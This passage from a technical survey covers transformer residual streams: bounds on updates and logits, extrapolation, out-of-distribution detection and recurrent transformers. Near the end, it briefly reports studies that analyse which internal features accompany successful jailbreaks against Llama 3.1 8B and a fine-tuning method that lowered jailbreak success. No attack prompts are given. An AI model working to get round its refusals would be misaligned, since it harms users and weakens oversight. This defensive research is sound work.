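| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Pre-norm | Grouped attention residuals | Hyper-connections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
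| Kimi Team | 528M active | 119B | 1.719 | 1.693 | 1.694 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350M | 10B | 2.731 | 2.697 | 2.708 |
| *Depth Memory* | 1.5B | 100B | 2.249 | 2.226 | 2.225 |

The first two rows use a simplified form of hyper-connections, and the losses in the last row are converted from perplexities. The gains are similar across the three studies, at 0.02 to 0.03. The last row is especially useful because the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

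*Depth Memory* also introduces a design that keeps the ordinary stream and adds a fixed-size memory of earlier outputs, which each layer can query. At 1.5 billion parameters, this design had a loss of 2.214, lower than all three alternatives. In smaller models, feeding layers only from the memory gave worse results than pre-norm. The plain sum is therefore still valuable even when a model can retrieve earlier outputs another way.

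### How much depth do ordinary models waste?

A better architecture can get more out of the same number of blocks, but that doesn't tell us what late blocks do in a trained pre-norm model, whose weights were learned with the plain residual sum. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, skipping a late layer affected the output about as much as skipping an early one, so the late layers clearly contributed.

The size of the gains is also evidence against large-scale waste. On the Kimi Team's fitted curve, doubling an ordinary model's compute would lower its loss by about 0.066, while attention residuals lowered it by 0.022. If half the blocks did nothing and the new method made them all useful, the gain should be closer to 0.066. The comparison is rough, because the method may recover only part of the waste and these models had only 12 to 17 blocks. Waste could be greater in deeper models.

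Removing blocks from the new architectures gives more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues' design keeps several parallel streams and moves each one part of the way toward every new output. In their pre-norm model, removing an early block was catastrophic, but removing a deeper one did little harm. In the new design, the damage was more even across depth, and removing the last block did the most, raising perplexity by 13.7. They could not remove the new design's first few blocks, so the comparison covers only part of the network. Still, the new design depended more on its late blocks and had a lower loss.

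Neither explanation is fully right. NAG's equal steps suggest that late updates do not have to shrink as a solver's do, and the experiment with the last eight outputs suggests that weak late updates are not the main problem. Ordinary late blocks may be making useful but rather similar contributions, as the averaging account holds, to a stream from which later blocks cannot easily retrieve individual early outputs.

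### Tools that assume a plain sum

With attention residuals, each sublayer receives its own weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of a shared running sum, so there is no single state at a given depth. Two consecutive inputs can differ both because of the output written between them and because the weights on older outputs changed. A low cosine similarity between these inputs therefore would not show that the sublayer wrote a large update.

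The logit lens also needs a new definition. Applying the unembedding to the input of a middle sublayer would use that sublayer's weights, which may suit its own computation rather than the final prediction. A closer equivalent would combine the outputs available so far using the output layer's weights.

Steering also works differently. In an ordinary model, the skip connections carry an added vector to every later block. With attention residuals, one would have to add the vector to a particular output. Each later sublayer would then receive it with a different weight, and adding it would also change those weights.

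Some of the earlier analysis still holds. Sublayer outputs still add together in one coordinate system, so cosines between updates remain meaningful. Apart from the final normalisation, each logit is still a sum of contributions, but the weights on those contributions vary from token to token.

The other designs stay closer to the plain sum. NAG's full stream is still the embedding plus a series of updates, each scaled to the length of the state it joins. In delta attention residuals, the stream is an ordinary sum, and only the sublayers' inputs differ from it. In hyper-connections, the mixing matrix moves information between streams but leaves their total almost unchanged, so the total is a weighted sum of the embedding and all the updates. Analyzing only that total would miss any information stored in the differences between streams.

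## What does the architecture guarantee for extreme inputs?

In a pre-norm transformer with fixed weights, no input can push a block's update or a logit beyond a certain size. This limit comes from normalisation and would hold even for random weights, so it does not guarantee that the model's answers are right or that its confidence is low. It matters mainly when someone feeds the model arbitrary vectors or edits its states directly, because the token embeddings for ordinary text all come from a fixed table.

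### A maximum length for every update

RMSNorm's gains can stretch a normalised state from its usual length of √d to at most

R = √d · max|γᵢ|

and LayerNorm's bias can add up to ‖β‖. In practice, both kinds of normalisation also add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which can only make the result shorter. Every sublayer's input therefore lies in a ball whose radius depends only on the normalisation parameters, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out for attention.

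Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which a matrix W can lengthen a vector. An attention head multiplies normalised states by a value matrix W_V, so each value vector is at most ‖W_V‖R long. The attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the weighted average of the value vectors cannot be longer than the longest one. The head then multiplies this average by an output matrix W_O, so its contribution is at most ‖W_O‖‖W_V‖R long. Adding these limits over all heads gives a limit for the attention sublayer, which is the same however long the context is.

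ReLU never lengthens a vector, so an ordinary MLP with matrices W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂ satisfies

‖m‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖(‖W₁‖R + ‖b₁‖) + ‖b₂‖

Other MLPs have a limit too, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a maximum. Adding the attention and MLP limits gives a maximum length Bₖ for block k's update. In the toy model, R is 2. Block 1's neuron takes one entry of the normalised state and subtracts 0.6, so B₁ is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Block 2 can write at most 2 × (−1, 0, 0, 2), so B₂ is about 4.47.

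The stream itself has no such limit. Its length is at most ‖h₀‖ + B₁ + … + Bₙ, and the starting vector h₀ could be arbitrarily long. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, make this point and prove that the final normalisation limits the output.

### Bounded logits and confident predictions

A token's logit cannot exceed ‖w‖R in magnitude, where w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and R is the radius of the sphere of normalised states. The unembedding stretches and rotates this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested this geometry on outputs from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. Each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's.

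Since the logits have a maximum, no token's probability can reach exactly 1, but it can come very close. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token whose logit is 20 higher than every other logit has a probability of 0.9998.

In the toy model, Y's logit can exceed X's by at most 8.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997 for Y. The embedding (−1, 0, 0, 4) reaches this maximum without activating either neuron. The model would assign Y this probability even if no similar vector had appeared in training.

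### Very long and very short states

Adding an update of length at most B moves the tip of the state to somewhere within a ball of radius B. If the state is longer than B, it can therefore turn by at most

arcsin(B/‖h‖)

A state 100 times as long as the largest possible update turns by at most 0.57 degrees in one block. Over 36 blocks with the same B, the updates add up to at most 36 percent of the state's original length, so the state turns by at most arcsin(0.36), or 21 degrees, in total. If the updates were orthogonal to the state and to one another, the total would be 3.4 degrees.

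A very short state behaves in the opposite way. If a block writes an update 100 times as long as the state, the new state points within 0.57 degrees of the update, and almost nothing of the old direction remains. (The block might also write a short update, since B is only a maximum.)

The toy model shows both effects when its embedding changes length but not direction. Block 1 writes the same update in all three cases.

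| Embedding | Turn in block 1 | Final probability of Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| (0.03, 0.04, 0, 0) | 87.1° | 0.9996 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 11.3° | 0.55 |
| (300, 400, 0, 0) | 0.1° | 0.23 |

With the long embedding, the model makes nearly the same prediction as it would with no blocks, while its prediction with the short one is confident and depends almost entirely on the blocks' outputs.

*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park et al., 2025) studies embeddings with overly large norms. Textual Inversion teaches an image generator about a particular object, such as someone's dog, by learning a new embedding for the generator's text encoder. The learned embeddings often had norms above 20, compared with about 0.4 for the ordinary vocabulary. When asked for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat, the generator might draw the dog but leave out the hat.

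The states of these tokens turned by an average of 21.3 degrees per block, compared with 33.5 degrees for embeddings trained at a normal length. A fifty-fold difference in length might suggest a much larger gap. Early updates may be much longer than an ordinary embedding, as they are in GPT-2, and would then still turn an overlong one considerably. The two sets of embeddings also differed in direction, so length may not explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by shortening the learned embeddings without changing their direction. The score for matching the prompt rose from 0.29 to 0.47, but similarity to the object fell from 0.56 to 0.24. Excessive length was therefore part of the problem, but the learned directions also depended on it.

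The rotation limit can be very loose in language models because it must allow for the largest update a block could write. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first token's norm in Llama 3.2 3B rises from 20 after the first block to 594 five blocks later, so at least one of those five blocks can write an update with a norm of about 115. A state would need a norm of about 11,500 to guarantee a turn of less than 0.57 degrees in that block, but states at later positions typically have norms of about 42 in the middle of the model.

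### Without normalisation

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a very different result for networks without normalisation. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. If one multiplies an input x by an increasing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are

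αVx + a

for a fixed matrix V and vector a. Unless V has two identical rows, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit for almost every x, and the top class's probability approaches 1.

The theorem also covers networks with skip connections, so the additive stream alone does not prevent this growth. If the toy model had no normalisation, Y's lead over X on the embedding α(3, 4, 0, 0) would be 33α − 5.4, which is 27.6 at α = 1 and about 3,295 at α = 100. With normalisation, Y's probability approaches 0.23 as α increases.

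Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. They also show that radial basis function networks, whose features shrink with distance from stored examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that adding a class for unfamiliar inputs can stop confidence in the original classes from approaching 1. A transformer's final normalisation stops the logits from growing, but it provides neither of these safeguards, so confidence can still be high or low.

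### One LayerNorm in an infinitely wide network

The limits above depend on the trained weights. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, wanted a limit that depends on the training data instead. They used the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the average prediction over random initialisations, after training to convergence, takes the form

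f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training inputs, the αᵢ are fixed numbers, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, Θ is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights, one taken at each input. It indicates how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other.

Without LayerNorm, the kernel Θ(x, x) of a fully connected ReLU network grows with the length of the input x. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some finite training sets then lead to unbounded predictions. They choose training inputs with positive cosines to one another, so that the growing terms do not all cancel. With one LayerNorm anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds a constant, and the average prediction is bounded for any finite training set.

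Their formula for that limit seems to contain a mistake, because it grows only with the square root of the largest training target. Suppose the only training example has a target of 100 and the network starts with a linear layer and a LayerNorm. The trained network predicts 100 for that example, but the formula gives a limit of 10. The standard kernel argument gives

|f(x)| ≤ max|yᵢ| · √(CN/λ)

where the yᵢ are the N training targets and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. In the example this gives 100, as it should. The main conclusion survives, although the limit can be very loose when λ is small.

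They also trained finite networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training range, networks without LayerNorm continued the local trend, which is correct for the straight line, while networks with LayerNorm soon levelled off.

The protein experiment was more favourable to LayerNorm. The networks learned to use nine features of a protein to predict a measure of its structural deviation, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On larger proteins, networks with LayerNorm explained 50 percent of the variance and those without it explained 31 percent. On proteins in the training size range, the figures were about 60 and 58 percent. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also keeps its predictions within a fixed range, but it explained only 27 percent of the variance on the larger proteins,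 so a limit on the output alone does not explain LayerNorm's advantage.

The theorem covers fully connected networks and certain architectures that begin with a linear layer and a LayerNorm. It does not transfer directly to pre-norm transformers, where the skip connections carry the unnormalised state past the LayerNorm.

### A limit for each network, but not one for all

Ziomek and colleagues also show that their result depends on training. For any number chosen in advance, they construct a network with a LayerNorm that fits the training data perfectly but can produce outputs larger than that number.

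To pass a number z through LayerNorm almost unchanged, one can place it in the vector (c, z, −z, −c), where c is a large constant. The mean is zero, and the standard deviation depends almost entirely on c as long as z is much smaller. LayerNorm then divides z by nearly the same number every time, and the next layer can undo the division. The result is

cz/√(c² + z²)

With c = 1,000, an input of 5 gives an output of 4.99994, but no output can exceed 1,000. Setting c to a million raises this limit to a million without noticeably changing the output for small inputs. The two networks would therefore be indistinguishable on a training set containing only small inputs.

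Each of these networks has a maximum output, but no single maximum applies to all of them. Similarly, the architecture guarantees that a given transformer has limits on its updates and logits, but these limits increase with the model's weights and gains. Calculating them requires the trained weights or a theory of how training determines those weights.

### Bounded but wrong

A model with a maximum output must fail on any task whose correct answers grow without limit. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained transformers from scratch on such a task and tested them. The models had to infer a polynomial from examples in the prompt and predict its value at a new point. They received the numbers as continuous inputs, so very large numbers could produce unusually long embedding vectors.

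During training, the polynomials' coefficients ranged from −1 to 1. The researchers then widened the range to between −σ and σ. Ordinary least squares still found the exact answer, but the transformers did not. The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines and, for comparison, the calculated error from always predicting zero.

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
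| With final normalisation | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Predictions from the normalised models levelled off at fixed values as the inputs grew. The models trained without a final normalisation had no such limit but failed about as badly. Naim and colleagues conclude that the final normalisation was not merely clipping the output of a correct method. When they multiplied every example value in a prompt by the same factor, the predictions of both kinds of model grew by less than that factor.

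They suggest attention is also responsible. As the new point moved further outside the training range, the first layer's heads concentrated on fewer positions, until they were effectively averaging over only about two. But spreading the attention more evenly did not fix the errors, even in models trained that way from the start.

### Where extreme vectors come from

Each token selects one row of a finite table, so text cannot produce an embedding with an arbitrarily large norm. If the context length is also capped, the number of possible inputs is finite, so even a network without normalisation would have a largest output. Unfamiliar text consists of familiar tokens in unusual combinations, or in sequences longer than those seen in training. It may send the stream in unusual directions, and we can't infer from limits on the stream's norm what the model will then predict.

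Extreme vectors can arise in models that take continuous inputs, such as measurements or learned embeddings, and when researchers edit a state directly. In steering, they add a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the state. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses steering in a simplified model without normalisation. In this model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as α increases. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier, which leaves a useful range of strengths before the probability concentrates on a few tokens.

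In a pre-norm transformer, the updates are limited in size, so if α is large enough, v outweighs both the original state and everything that later blocks can add. The final state then points almost exactly along v. The logits remain finite, but the next-token probabilities at that position approach the same values whatever the prompt was.

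## What do language models do with unfamiliar inputs?

There is some evidence for three behaviours on unfamiliar inputs. A model may make a default prediction that largely ignores the input. It may apply familiar features that do not fit, such as treating noise in a photograph as wrinkles on a face. Or its output may change greatly in response to small changes in the input, as at the boundary between two stable regions. The limits on a transformer's logits allow all three.

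Most of the evidence that models fall back on a default output for unfamiliar inputs comes from image classifiers. In language models, unfamiliar text often affects how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and several methods use this to detect such text. How well they work depends heavily on the kind of text, and detecting an unfamiliar input does not by itself help a model answer it.

"Unfamiliar" also means different things in different experiments. Training data drawn from much of the web includes most kinds of ordinary text, so some researchers count a text as unfamiliar if it differs from a chosen reference set, even if the model was trained on plenty of similar text. Others train a small model from scratch so they know exactly what was in its training data.

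### A default prediction

The best constant prediction is the output that would give a network the lowest average training loss if it had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier trained on 70 percent cats and 30 percent dogs, it is a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. For a language model, it would be each token's overall frequency in the training data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that networks drift towards this prediction as inputs become less like the training data. They trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple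 classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions came to the best constant prediction.

The pattern held for three loss functions. With one of them, the network predicted both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar images, so the outputs did not all shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Features from training images lay mostly along the few directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most. Features from unfamiliar images lay less along those directions, so the matrix's output was smaller, and the effect grew from layer to layer. With less signal from the input, the biases had more influence. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the network's output was close to the best constant prediction.

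Some inputs were exceptions. Adversarial images of digits, which an attacker alters slightly to fool the classifier, produced longer features and moved the predictions away from the default. Speckled "impulse" noise on photographs of faces had the same effect in a network that estimated age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it was applying a learned feature to images where that feature did not indicate age.

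The evidence from text is weaker. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews by new users that DistilBERT had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average prediction towards the constant.

### Would a pre-norm stream drift the same way?

In a pre-norm transformer, a change in the state's direction could weaken a sublayer's response, if the new direction is one that the sublayer's matrices map close to zero. Shrinking the whole state cannot do this, because normalisation restores its length before each sublayer.

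In the toy model, the prediction for an unfamiliar embedding depends on which directions the blocks happen to use. The embedding (0, −1, 0, 0) activates neither neuron and gives both tokens a logit of zero, so each has a probability of 0.5. The embedding (0, −100, 0, 0) gives the same result. But (0, 0, 1, 0) strongly activates the neuron in block 2, and the final probability of Y is 0.9996, even though all three embeddings could be equally unfamiliar.

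Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in small image networks with LayerNorm, which fits this directional explanation. But those networks had no residual stream, and DistilBERT, the only transformer they tested, is post-norm.

In a residual stream, the skip connections would carry the embedding to the end even if every block wrote only a constant vector. The constants would determine the prediction only if their sum were much longer than the embedding. This is plausible in GPT-2, whose first update is already much longer than the embedding. Llama models have no biases in their attention and MLP matrices, so a constant would have to come from elsewhere. One possible source is attention to the first token, whose state hardly depends on the text.

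Part of the state stays much the same when the text makes no sense. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* averages the states at each position over many sequences, which leaves the part that depends only on position. In ordinary text, these averages trace a smooth curve that occupies about ten dimensions. In BLOOM, they did the same with random tokens. This shows that the model still tracks position, but the averaging would hide any erratic behaviour in individual sequences.

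### Sharper transitions between layers

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measured how strongly each layer reacts to small changes. Their method, BLOOD, uses the matrix M of derivatives of the next layer's state with respect to the current one. The score is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries:

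‖M‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ²

For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix scores 2. The earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), which can make an error five times as long, scores 26.6.

Computing every entry of M would be slow, so the sum of its squared entries is estimated using random vectors v and w. Their entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value of (w · Mv)² is the sum of the squared entries of M, because the cross terms in the expanded square average to zero. The estimate is the mean of (w · Mv)² over 50 pairs of vectors.

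They fine-tuned two models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text-classification datasets, and took unfamiliar inputs from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a varied collection of text. The table compares BLOOD at the last transition between layers with two other methods. One treats a low top-class probability as a sign of unfamiliarity. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the training examples relative to how much those examples vary. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar text scores higher than a random familiar one.

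| Model and familiar dataset | BLOOD | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa, patents | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| ELECTRA, patents | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ELECTRA, AG News | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

BLOOD at the last transition beat top-class probability on five of the eight datasets with RoBERTa and seven with ELECTRA. Mahalanobis distance did better than BLOOD in 15 of the 16 cases but, unlike BLOOD, it requires the training data. BLOOD was much weaker when the unfamiliar texts resembled the familiar ones. When half the topics in a set of newsgroup posts counted as unfamiliar, its AUROC was about 0.62 with both models.

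Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning suggested that the difference comes from fine-tuning. In ELECTRA, fine-tuning usually changed the states of familiar texts more than those of unfamiliar ones. It smoothed the transitions for familiar texts and left those for unfamiliar texts about as sharp as before. In RoBERTa, on the four most complex datasets, the states of unfamiliar texts changed about as much as those of familiar texts or more, and their transitions became sharper. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that a harder task requires larger changes to the model, which also affect inputs outside the task.

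Results on an easier task supported this account. With only two classes of patents, BLOOD's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.80 for RoBERTa and from 0.97 to 0.72 for ELECTRA, while the AUROC of top-class probability rose to 0.90 and 0.93, respectively.

Sharper transitions are some evidence of erratic behaviour, since a small change to an unfamiliar text's state can have a larger effect on the next layer. But the score measures only the effect of very small changes, and a large derivative does not make the prediction wrong. The texts were also unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning task.

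RoBERTa and ELECTRA are post-norm models, and the score would mean something different in a pre-norm stream. If J is the derivative of a block's update and d is the width of the stream, then

‖I + J‖² = d + 2 tr(J) + ‖J‖²

where tr(J) is the sum of J's diagonal entries. The first term is the same for every input. The others depend on the state's length: doubling it halves J and cuts ‖J‖² to a quarter. In a pre-norm model, BLOOD could therefore partly measure the token norm.

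### Extra features in misspelled text

A sparse autoencoder approximates a state as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a long learned list. For a state x, it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping the entries of z small, so most are zero. Each nonzero entry is an active feature.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used this method to examine how a model processes misspellings. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that should contain almost no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the tokenizer divided a word. They then trained autoencoders on the model's states and introduced typos into new stories. The number of different features active in a story rose with the share of misspelled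 words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30 percent more features were active at layer 6 than in the clean text.

They call the additional features spurious and infer that the model represents concepts that are not in the text. That would be an example of the second behaviour, in which the model uses familiar features that do not fit. But misspelled text also contains a greater variety of letter combinations, and some of the extra features may represent these correctly. Others may come from the autoencoder, which was trained only on clean text and may need more features to approximate an unusual state, even if the model represents no concepts that are absent from the text. Training a second autoencoder on both clean and misspelled text would help distinguish these explanations.

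The researchers also misspelled words in MMLU's exam questions. With typos in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1 to 74.9 for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3 to 86.5 for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The last model's written reasoning usually showed that it had detected the typos. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell, but this does not show that the extra features caused the errors.

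Misspelling 5 percent of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 7.3 points, and raising the share to 75 percent lowered it by only another 6.1. If each typo did similar damage, most of the loss would have come after the first 5 percent. Perhaps a few typos are enough to disrupt the recall of memorised questions. The losses were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models had seen in training, which fits this explanation.

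Suresh and colleagues then examined jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They chose the 100 features most correlated with success against Llama 3.1 8B. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these on average, and unsuccessful ones 5.3. This gap is weak evidence that successful jailbreaks are unfamiliar, because choosing features for their correlation with success makes such a gap likely. Successful prompts also had more active features in total at the last token, a measure that doesn't depend on that choice.

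### Can a state's path reveal unfamiliar text?

If unfamiliar text disturbs how blocks refine a state, the sequence of states from layer to layer should look unusual. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested this with nine measurements, mainly on Qwen3-0.6B. Five measure the state-to-state cosine at various depths, two measure how much states differ between tokens, and two compare the lengths and directions of attention and MLP outputs. A detector learns the typical values of these measurements from familiar texts alone and scores a new text by its distance from them.

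Text length can make detectors of unfamiliar inputs look better than they are. One comparison method had an AUROC of 0.92 at separating spam from ordinary messages. When Saghir compared messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance.

With length controlled, a classifier trained on labelled examples could still use the nine measurements to separate hateful tweets from others, with an AUROC of 0.64. But the distance score, using the same measurements, had an AUROC of 0.44. It ranked the hateful tweets, which were supposed to be the unfamiliar ones, as slightly more normal than the rest. The same reversal appeared in new tests on toxic comments (0.47) and ironic tweets (0.44). For spam, the distance score worked in the expected direction (0.74).

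The reversal occurs because a group can have an unusual average and still be tightly clustered. The hateful tweets showed this pattern. A group's mean squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre from that point plus its spread around the centre. Suppose the familiar texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 9, and the unfamiliar texts are centred one unit away with a spread of 4. The mean squared distances are then 9 and 5, so the unfamiliar texts are closer on average.

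Saghir tested the explanation by stretching or shrinking the unfamiliar group around its centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC for hateful tweets rose from 0.44 to 0.55, but the AUROC for spam fell from 0.74 to 0.64. Spread affects the ranking, but correcting for it does not always help. Reversing the score would not help in general either, because it takes labelled examples to know whether higher scores indicate familiar or unfamiliar inputs.

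The hateful and ironic tweets are unfamiliar only in relation to the reference texts, so these results are only weak evidence about text that is new to a model. They do show that an unusual path is not a general sign of unfamiliarity. A simpler score based on the final layer beat the nine measurements on all six datasets of news topics and user requests. With world news as familiar and sports news as unfamiliar, the simpler score had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the nine measurements.

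Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) had more success in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* by recording which features follow one another from layer to layer. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten strongest features at each layer of Gemma 2. They used familiar texts to estimate p(j | i), the probability that feature j is active in a layer when feature i was active in the layer before. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of active features, so rare transitions raise the score.

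In one comparison, checking whether individual features had appeared in familiar texts gave an average AUROC of 0.84. Checking pairs of features from adjacent layers raised it to 0.92, and adding a third layer did not improve it further. Using the strongest raw coordinates of the stream instead of autoencoder features gave an AUROC of only 0.75.

Shaheen and Mendelson also compared their transition score with a strong alternative, which measures how much fine-tuning on familiar texts changes the probability a model gives to a new text. The transition score did better when one AG News topic was familiar and the other three were not, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 for the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the alternative. The alternative separated newsgroup posts from very different texts almost perfectly, and it also did better on CLINC150, a set of requests covering 150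 narrow purposes (0.87 compared with 0.74). Shaheen and Mendelson think the autoencoder's features are too coarse to distinguish so many purposes.

Some of the misses were reasonable. When business news was the familiar topic, the technology articles that looked most familiar were often about company earnings.

These results do not contradict Saghir's. A state-to-state cosine measures only how far the state turned, while a feature transition gives some information about the direction. The direction seems more useful for recognising a topic, though the two studies used different models and tests.

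Other detectors learn from labelled examples of both kinds of text. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) measured how the variation in a model's activations was distributed over directions, and trained a small recurrent network on how these measurements changed as the model generated text. The network separated general questions from legal ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.96 across seven models. The study used only one pair of datasets, so the network may have learned to tell those two sources apart rather than to detect unfamiliar text in general.

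### From detection to better answers

A model that recognises an unfamiliar input still needs a suitable response, and Kang and colleagues showed how a default output could provide one. Suppose a correct label scores 1 point, a wrong label scores −4, and abstaining scores 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so a network trained to predict these rewards has a default that favours abstaining. In experiments on four image datasets, such networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and scored higher than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained.

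The training objective therefore determines how cautious the default is. A language model that fell back on token frequencies would assign high probability to common words such as "the", which wouldn't tell a user that the model lacked an answer.

Suresh and colleagues used detection to choose training examples. They scored each misspelled story by

‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the autoencoder's typical error and pᵢ is how often feature i is active in the training data. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one active once in a thousand cases has a weight of 6.9. Fine-tuning the small GPT-2 on high-scoring stories gave a loss on misspelled text over 3 percent lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring tenth. Choosing stories by this score also worked better than choosing them by Mahalanobis distance or by the entropy of the model's predictions.

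In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to make its features for noisy speech transcripts resemble those for clean text. Exact-match accuracy on questions about the noisy transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent. Accuracy on the clean versions rose almost as much, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent, so the gap narrowed by only about one point. Most of the gain seems to come from the model getting better at the task in general.

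The same method lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on new prompts from 46 to 7 percent, with almost no loss on MMLU. The training target was the average features of prompts the model had refused, so the training may have taught the model to refuse jailbreaks without making them any more familiar to it.

### Repeating a block on larger problems

If each block refines an estimate, a model should handle a harder problem by applying the same block more times. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent transformer that works this way. Each problem they gave it is a network of variables, where some have given values and the others follow from them by addition, subtraction or multiplication, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. For example, if two variables are 20 +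 2 = 22 and 2 + 6 = 8, their product is 176, which leaves a remainder of 15. Both sums must be computed before the product, so longer chains of variables need more steps in sequence.

The models were trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable was right. Ordinary transformers trained to write out their steps did well on familiar sizes, but their accuracy fell rapidly on larger ones. The recurrent model perfectly solved problems several times larger than those it was trained on.

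Recurrence was only one of four changes. The other three were training the model on the correct intermediate results, converting its internal states to discrete values between steps, and teaching it to correct its own errors. The discrete values keep the states in the same form however many times the block runs, a safeguard that an ordinary residual stream lacks.

The result shows that a transformer can generalise to larger problems by repeating a computation. It gives only limited support to the refinement hypothesis, because working out a new variable is closer to the circuit view than to improving a guess, although error correction is closer to refinement. Ordinary language models also lack the training that made this generalisation possible, and the experiments on Llama 3.1 found no sign that the model uses more of its depth on harder problems.

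### Do small or orthogonal updates make a model more robust?

None of these studies tests this. BLOOD comes closest to measuring stability, but it uses a layer's derivative, which does not determine the size or angle of the layer's update. A block that always writes the same long vector has a derivative of zero, while a block that writes short vectors may write a completely different one after a small change in its input. Saghir's measurements do depend on update size and angle, but the study uses them to detect unfamiliar text and does not relate them to the quality of the model's answers.

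The geometry gives no clear prediction either. A small update limits how far one block can turn the state in a wrong direction, but also how far a later block can correct the error. An orthogonal update can overwrite information that later blocks need, as in the toy model.

An architecture that sets the relative update size directly, such as NAG, would allow a proper test. Researchers could train several versions with different maximum update sizes, match them for loss on familiar text, and compare how much accuracy each loses on misspelled questions or larger problems.
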